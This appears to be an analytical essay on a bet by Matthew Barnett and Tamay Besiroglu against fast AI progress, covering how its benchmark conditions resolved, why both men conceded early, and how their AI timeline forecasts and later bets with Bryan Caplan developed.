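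A commenter had suggested letting any self-driving service count, such as Waymo, which carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. That would have been a better test of the technology, because the condition as written depended partly on whether one company would publish an unflattering number.

Barnett later said he wasn't sure what he had been thinking. He had wanted a bar at about human level, but then realized that most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives, so he thought he had set it too low. This seems too harsh on himself, because the bar was probably not far from human level. 100,000 miles would be an easy target if the condition covered only crashes, but it also covered gross traffic violations and failures to arrive. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year takes nearly eight years to cover 100,000 miles, and plenty of drivers run a red light at least once in that time.

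### The written terms as a whole

| Condition | On 1 January 2026 | Date met | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Probably not met | – | Errors in the answer key hold down scores in some subjects |
| Training run | Probably not met, open to dispute | July 2025, if at all | Which cloud price counts |
| MATH | Met on an ordinary reading | May 2024 | Contamination |
| APPS | Not met | – | Labs had stopped reporting scores |
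| IMO | Met | July 2025 | Outsiders could not inspect how the labs ran their models |
| Dishes | Very probably not met | – | Demonstrations lacked a failure rate |
| Tesla | Probably not met | – | Tesla's crash figures leave out prevented mistakes |

Barnett and Besiroglu would lose if two conditions were met. On an ordinary reading, they lost the 2026 bet in July 2025, when the gold medal became the second condition met, after the MATH score. They also lost the 2030 bet then, since it used the same conditions with a later deadline.

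If a judge rejected the MATH scores because of contamination, only the IMO condition would be left. Barnett and Besiroglu would then have won the 2026 bet, unless Tomás B. persuaded the judge to price Grok 4's training at the AWS rate.

A fair judge probably wouldn't apply the cheating rule literally. Read that way, it would void a score over a single leaked problem, and hardly any modern model could pass. It would also rule out most MMLU and APPS scores, making three of the seven conditions almost impossible to meet, which can't be what either side thought they were betting on.

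It makes more sense to ask whether contamination made the difference between passing and failing. For Google's 91.1% in May 2024 it easily could have, because memorizing about one problem in 90 would have been enough. OpenAI's 94.8% that September has a larger margin. There is also some evidence that contamination had little effect on leading models. A commenter under the bet pointed out that the company Scale wrote new grade-school mathematics problems to match an older benchmark, and found that GPT and Claude models did nearly as well on the new ones. The commenter added that changing the numbers in a problem, as the critics of MATH had done, can make it harder for anyone. The MATH condition should therefore probably count as met, though it is a slightly uncomfortable basis for deciding a bet.

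Excluding MATH would matter less for the 2030 bet, which has $1,500 at stake. Helm-Burger would already have one condition met and four more years for another. He might even be able to meet another himself by running a current model on APPS, since the terms didn't require a lab to publish the score.

By then, forecasters gave the bettors little chance of winning. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?* stood at 9% in September 2024 and 8% in February 2025. The question on the 2030 bet was at about 2% on both dates. Together, these prices imply that if the pair won the 2026 bet, they would have about a one-in-four chance of also winning the 2030 bet. Few people traded on either question, so the exact numbers don't mean much. On the ordinary reading of the terms, the correct answer to both questions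 is no.

Barnett commented on the 2026 market that he and Besiroglu would very likely lose "unless something weird happens", such as people no longer publishing results on the benchmarks. People did more or less stop publishing results on one of them, APPS.

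## How the bettors conceded and what they forecast afterwards

Barnett made that comment in March 2023, at about the time he conceded. His confidence had been falling since the previous summer.

### From doubt to payment

After Minerva's result on MATH in June 2022, Barnett put the pair's chance of winning at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. Those are the break-even figures, so by his own estimate he could no longer expect to profit from either bet. In a later comment he admitted to careless drafting and worried that his credibility would "blow up" if he lost. He wrote that he had never been very confident of winning, "just enough so that the bet seemed worth it". He hoped that this would be his last update until the bet resolved.

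Barnett and Besiroglu added a note at the top of their offer that Barnett now expected to lose. The note is dated 4 November 2022, which may be a slip for December, because it links to a post that he published on 5 December.

Barnett then reviewed all seven conditions in a comment under the offer. He seems to have posted it early on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. He probably wrote it before the release, since he extrapolated the trend in MMLU scores without mentioning GPT-4's new record. He concluded that the bet had been "really bad in hindsight", even for someone with medium or long timelines. He was shocked that he had reasoned poorly about almost every condition, and surprised that so few people had tried to take his money. One reader wondered whether this meant that people on the forum didn't believe in the short timelines they talked about. Barnett's kinder explanation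 was that few of them had looked closely enough at the benchmarks to see how weak some were.

Barnett conceded on 16 March. He thought he would very probably lose, though he hadn't yet, and that if he did win it would be on a technicality. He also had a more personal reason, which was that people were already declaring victory over him and he did not look forward to years of it.

Some people declared the bet lost on poor grounds. One commenter thought the MMLU condition was almost certain to be met because of GPT-4's average score, and the training-run condition because OpenAI and Google were in an arms race and would surely have a billion-dollar machine by the end of 2023. Barnett called this overconfident, since neither a high average nor a big computer was enough under the terms. The commenter was right that Barnett would lose, but both conditions were probably still unmet at the start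 of 2026.

Barnett did not ask Besiroglu to join him in conceding. Besiroglu conceded separately on 23 December 2023 and doesn't seem to have publicly explained why. Both men paid. One of the winners, presumably Helm-Burger, promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research and accepted the early settlement, but reserved the right to reverse it and return the payment "should the world turn out unexpectedly in our favor".

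Settling early cost the bettors little. The difference between winning and losing was $1,000 on the 2026 bet and $2,000 on the 2030 bet. If they still had a 10% chance of winning the first and a 5% chance of winning the second, paying at once cost them an expected 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.05 × $2,000 = $200 in total. For the takers, early payment also eased the old worry that their winnings would arrive too late to be useful.

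After Barnett and Besiroglu conceded, nobody had a financial reason to apply the written terms. No judge had to decide whether the MATH scores counted, or which cloud price to use in valuing a training run. Conceding early also made AI progress look faster than the terms imply. In March 2023, a commenter was struck that anyone could lose such a bet within a year. On an ordinary reading of the terms, AI did not meet the second condition until July 2025, 28 months after Barnett conceded and 19 months after Besiroglu did.

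### Barnett's forecasts

Barnett had set out his case for long timelines in 2021. He argued that most technologies take decades after their invention to have a wide impact, that people were overestimating how general recent AI was, and that regulation would slow AI as it had slowed nuclear power. A critic accepted that such effects exist but thought they might add five years to a forecast, not nearly enough to justify one of 50 years.

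By December 2022 Barnett's forecast had changed considerably. In *Updating my AI timelines* he gave a median of 2047 for transformative AI, which he defined as AI that brings yearly world economic growth above 30%, or an event of comparable significance. His mode, the single most likely year, was around 2035. The median was much later than the mode because he saw many possible causes of long delay, which raise the median without changing the mode. If he left out coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that his whole picture was wrong, he leaned weakly toward a date before 2039.

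He gave several reasons for the change:

- He had thought that language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin the result. ChatGPT persuaded him that this was a much weaker barrier. He put the change down to his own earlier ignorance, because he had used GPT-3 with poor prompts and underrated it.
- He had built a forecasting model, and its median came out at 2037. He didn't trust it much, but he trusted it more than his intuition.
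- He had underestimated the gains from larger training runs, and the chance that companies would soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training.
- He thought AI might speed up AI research.
- Almost everyone else was shortening their timelines, and he thought this deserved weight even after allowing for a bandwagon effect.
- He now expected regulation to cause a delay of 3 to 10 years, where he had previously imagined 20.

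Barnett's lower estimate of regulatory delay, which is separate from his view of what AI could do, probably explains much of the change in his forecast. He later said that his median around early 2021 was about 2070, so he had brought it forward by about 23 years. The shorter delay alone accounts for 10 to 17 of those years, if the median moves one for one with the delay.

One commenter predicted that Barnett's median would fall by at least another five years within a year. Barnett thought this was possible, but said he was already trying to account for GPT-4, which he expected to be very impressive. When he conceded the bet in March 2023, after GPT-4's release, his forecast for transformative AI was still 2047, as it had been in December.

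His next detailed forecast came in March 2025, on a podcast by Epoch AI, where he then worked. He thought his timelines were close to the shortest there. He expected economic growth to exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row within 10 to 15 years, and the abilities needed for 30% growth to arrive in about the same time or sooner. He expected 30% growth itself to take 20 years or slightly more.

| When | Milestone | Barnett's median |
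|---|---|---|
| About early 2021 | AI scores very highly on college exams | About 2030 |
| About early 2021 | AI radically transforms the human condition | About 2070 |
| December 2022 | 30% yearly growth, or a comparable event | 2047 |
| March 2023 | AI scores very highly on college exams | 2025 |
| March 2023 | AI radically transforms the human condition | 2047 |
| March 2025 | Growth above 5% for a couple of years | 2035 to 2040 |
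| March 2025 | AI able to cause 30% growth | 2035 to 2040, or earlier |
| March 2025 | 30% yearly growth | 2045 or slightly later |

His forecast for 30% growth had hardly changed in over two years. He explained that even if AI could do everything as well as people, he was only 70% to 80% sure that growth would become that fast. This makes his median date considerably later, because at 75%, the chance of 30% growth reaches one half only when the chance that such AI exists reaches two thirds.

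### The bets with Bryan Caplan

In January 2023, two months before he conceded, Barnett was still formally betting against AI's scores on MMLU, but he also bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would do well on economics exams. Caplan had given ChatGPT a D on his labor economics midterm. Under the terms Caplan set out in *AI Bet!*, he will give his six latest midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029, and Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A on at least five. Barnett paid his own $500 in advance.

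Caplan had estimated from base rates that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised. Three months later, a reader ran the same midterm through GPT-4. Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73 out of 100, which was above the 60 needed for an A and enough for fourth place in the class. He had expected perhaps a C that year and a B in three years. Barnett had also graded GPT-4's answers and given it an A, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, though he wasn't yet sure that an existing model could win the bet.

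Caplan publicly changed his mind about AI, writing that base rates had "clearly failed" him, but he didn't concede. He still saw a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck, and inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. Traders on Manifold later put his chance of winning at 7%. Barnett had conceded a bet in a rather similar position, which suggests that when people concede depends a good deal on temperament.

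In July 2023 Barnett and Caplan bet on economic growth, on terms Caplan described in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if world output in any year before 2043 exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30%. Caplan would then pay him the current value of $2,000 of S&P 500 shares bought in July 2023. Otherwise, Barnett pays Caplan the value of $500 of shares bought at that time. They used shares because $2,000 in cash would be trivial after such growth. Barnett breaks even if his chance of winning is 20%, so he could reasonably take the bet even with a median forecast of 2047. He had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders at the same four-to-one odds. He can also win that bet if world energy use jumps by 30%.

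Barnett and Caplan disagree more about the economy than about AI. Barnett argued that people can copy software cheaply and build computers much faster than they can raise children, so a workforce of AIs could grow very quickly. Caplan answered that hundreds of real-world bottlenecks, above all political ones, hold back every technology, and asked how output could "more than double in a year" when building permits take a decade. The terms require much less than a doubling, but his point about permits would apply to 30% growth too.

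### Besiroglu's forecasts

Besiroglu is an even clearer example of someone who lost this bet but kept fairly long timelines. In April 2025, shortly after founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, he and Ege Erdil appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel introduced them as having timelines of 2045 or later. The 2045 figure was Erdil's, for AI that can do everything a remote worker does. Besiroglu's timeline was shorter by about five years or 20%, which gives roughly 2040 or 2041.

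Besiroglu reasoned from the pace of earlier breakthroughs. Over about ten years, AI had learned to play complex games, then to use language, then to reason, write code and do some mathematics. That was about one major ability every three years, and each had required roughly a thousandfold increase in computing. He thought training could grow by perhaps another 1,000 to 10,000 times before it took up a sizable share of world output. That growth would yield about one more major ability, but he suspected that AI still lacked several, including coherence over long periods and the capacity to act independently. He would change his mind substantially if an AI could finish an unfamiliar, newly released video game, or if OpenAI's revenue reached $500 billion. Revenue of $100 billion would not have surprised him much.

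This argument's weak point is that the number of remaining abilities depends on how finely one divides them. Patel objected that reasoning had also looked hard until a small amount of extra training produced it. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looked easy only because it built on years of earlier work.

Besiroglu was far more optimistic about mathematics. In *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025), a question on Manifold, he described betting the mathematician Daniel Litt that by March 2030 AI could write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without detailed guidance and for at most $100,000 of computing per paper. He thus expected AI to do research at the level of leading mathematicians about ten years before it could do every remote job.

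He saw a similar gap in programming. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that AI already beat most engineers on narrow coding tasks but was far from replacing them. Besiroglu also did not steadily shorten his timelines after conceding. The forecasting company FutureSearch, in its 2026 comparison *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, identified him as an exception among researchers, most of whom shortened their timelines between 2023 and 2025.

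### Whether the loss confirmed short timelines

Two days after Barnett conceded, a commenter told him he should shorten his timelines again. The commenter saw the bet as a test of Not Relevant's claim that AI would become extremely dangerous in three to seven years. Slow progress would have disproved the claim, the commenter argued, and since progress had been fast, it was rational to believe it and expect such AI between 2025 and 2029. Others later drew the same conclusion. Three years after the alarm post, a reader commented that it had been right and that the people who disagreed had lost their bets.

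Barnett replied that the answer depended on what people meant by AGI. If it meant very high scores on college exams, his median had fallen from about 2030 to 2025. But he said regulation or war could delay radical change in the human condition for a long time, even if the software was very impressive.

The commenter's argument also has a logical gap. Surviving a test is strong evidence for a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. Suppose a reader gives short timelines a 30% chance, and thinks that Barnett and Besiroglu would lose with 95% probability if timelines are short and 80% if they are not. After the loss, the reader's belief should be

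0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 34%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 80% chance of a loss in a world without short timelines. If that chance were only 40%, the same reader would end up at about 50%. In April 2022, when Barnett held long timelines, he already thought he would more likely than not lose the 2030 bet, which suggests the chance is above 50%. At 60%, the reader would go from 30% to about 40%, so short timelines would still be less likely than not.

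On Manifold, Barnett gave two reasons for losing: his timelines had been "simply too long", and he had not thought carefully about the milestones. He realized that past trends already implied he would lose unless progress slowed a lot. The more the second reason explains the loss, the weaker the loss is as evidence about transformative AI. The second reason is convenient, since almost anyone who loses a bet can decide afterwards that the test was too easy. But Barnett had insisted on the gap between benchmark scores and economic change in April 2022, before any of the results came in, and he also admitted to the first, less flattering reason.

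### The original claim in December 2026

Three to seven years from April 2022 is April 2025 to April 2029, so Not Relevant's window has more than two years left. Forecasts have moved toward it. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029, just outside the window, to mid-2028, inside it. An automated coder is an AI that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using for software engineering. Kokotajlo has long had short timelines, so his median alone is limited evidence. But FutureSearch found that everyone in its comparison who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

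The evidence is mixed. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, covers rapidly growing AI revenue and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, but also AI's difficulty running a business and four reasons long timelines are still possible.

Not Relevant claimed only a better than 30% chance, which now looks reasonable. Barnett and Besiroglu's description of the claim as "strongly overstated" is hard to defend when a well-known forecaster's median for automating AI companies' programming falls within the window. The claim may never be definitively judged, because Not Relevant didn't define "extremely dangerous levels of capability". Even if April 2029 passes with no AI that anyone would describe that way, 30% may have been a fair estimate, since events with a 30% chance usually don't happen.
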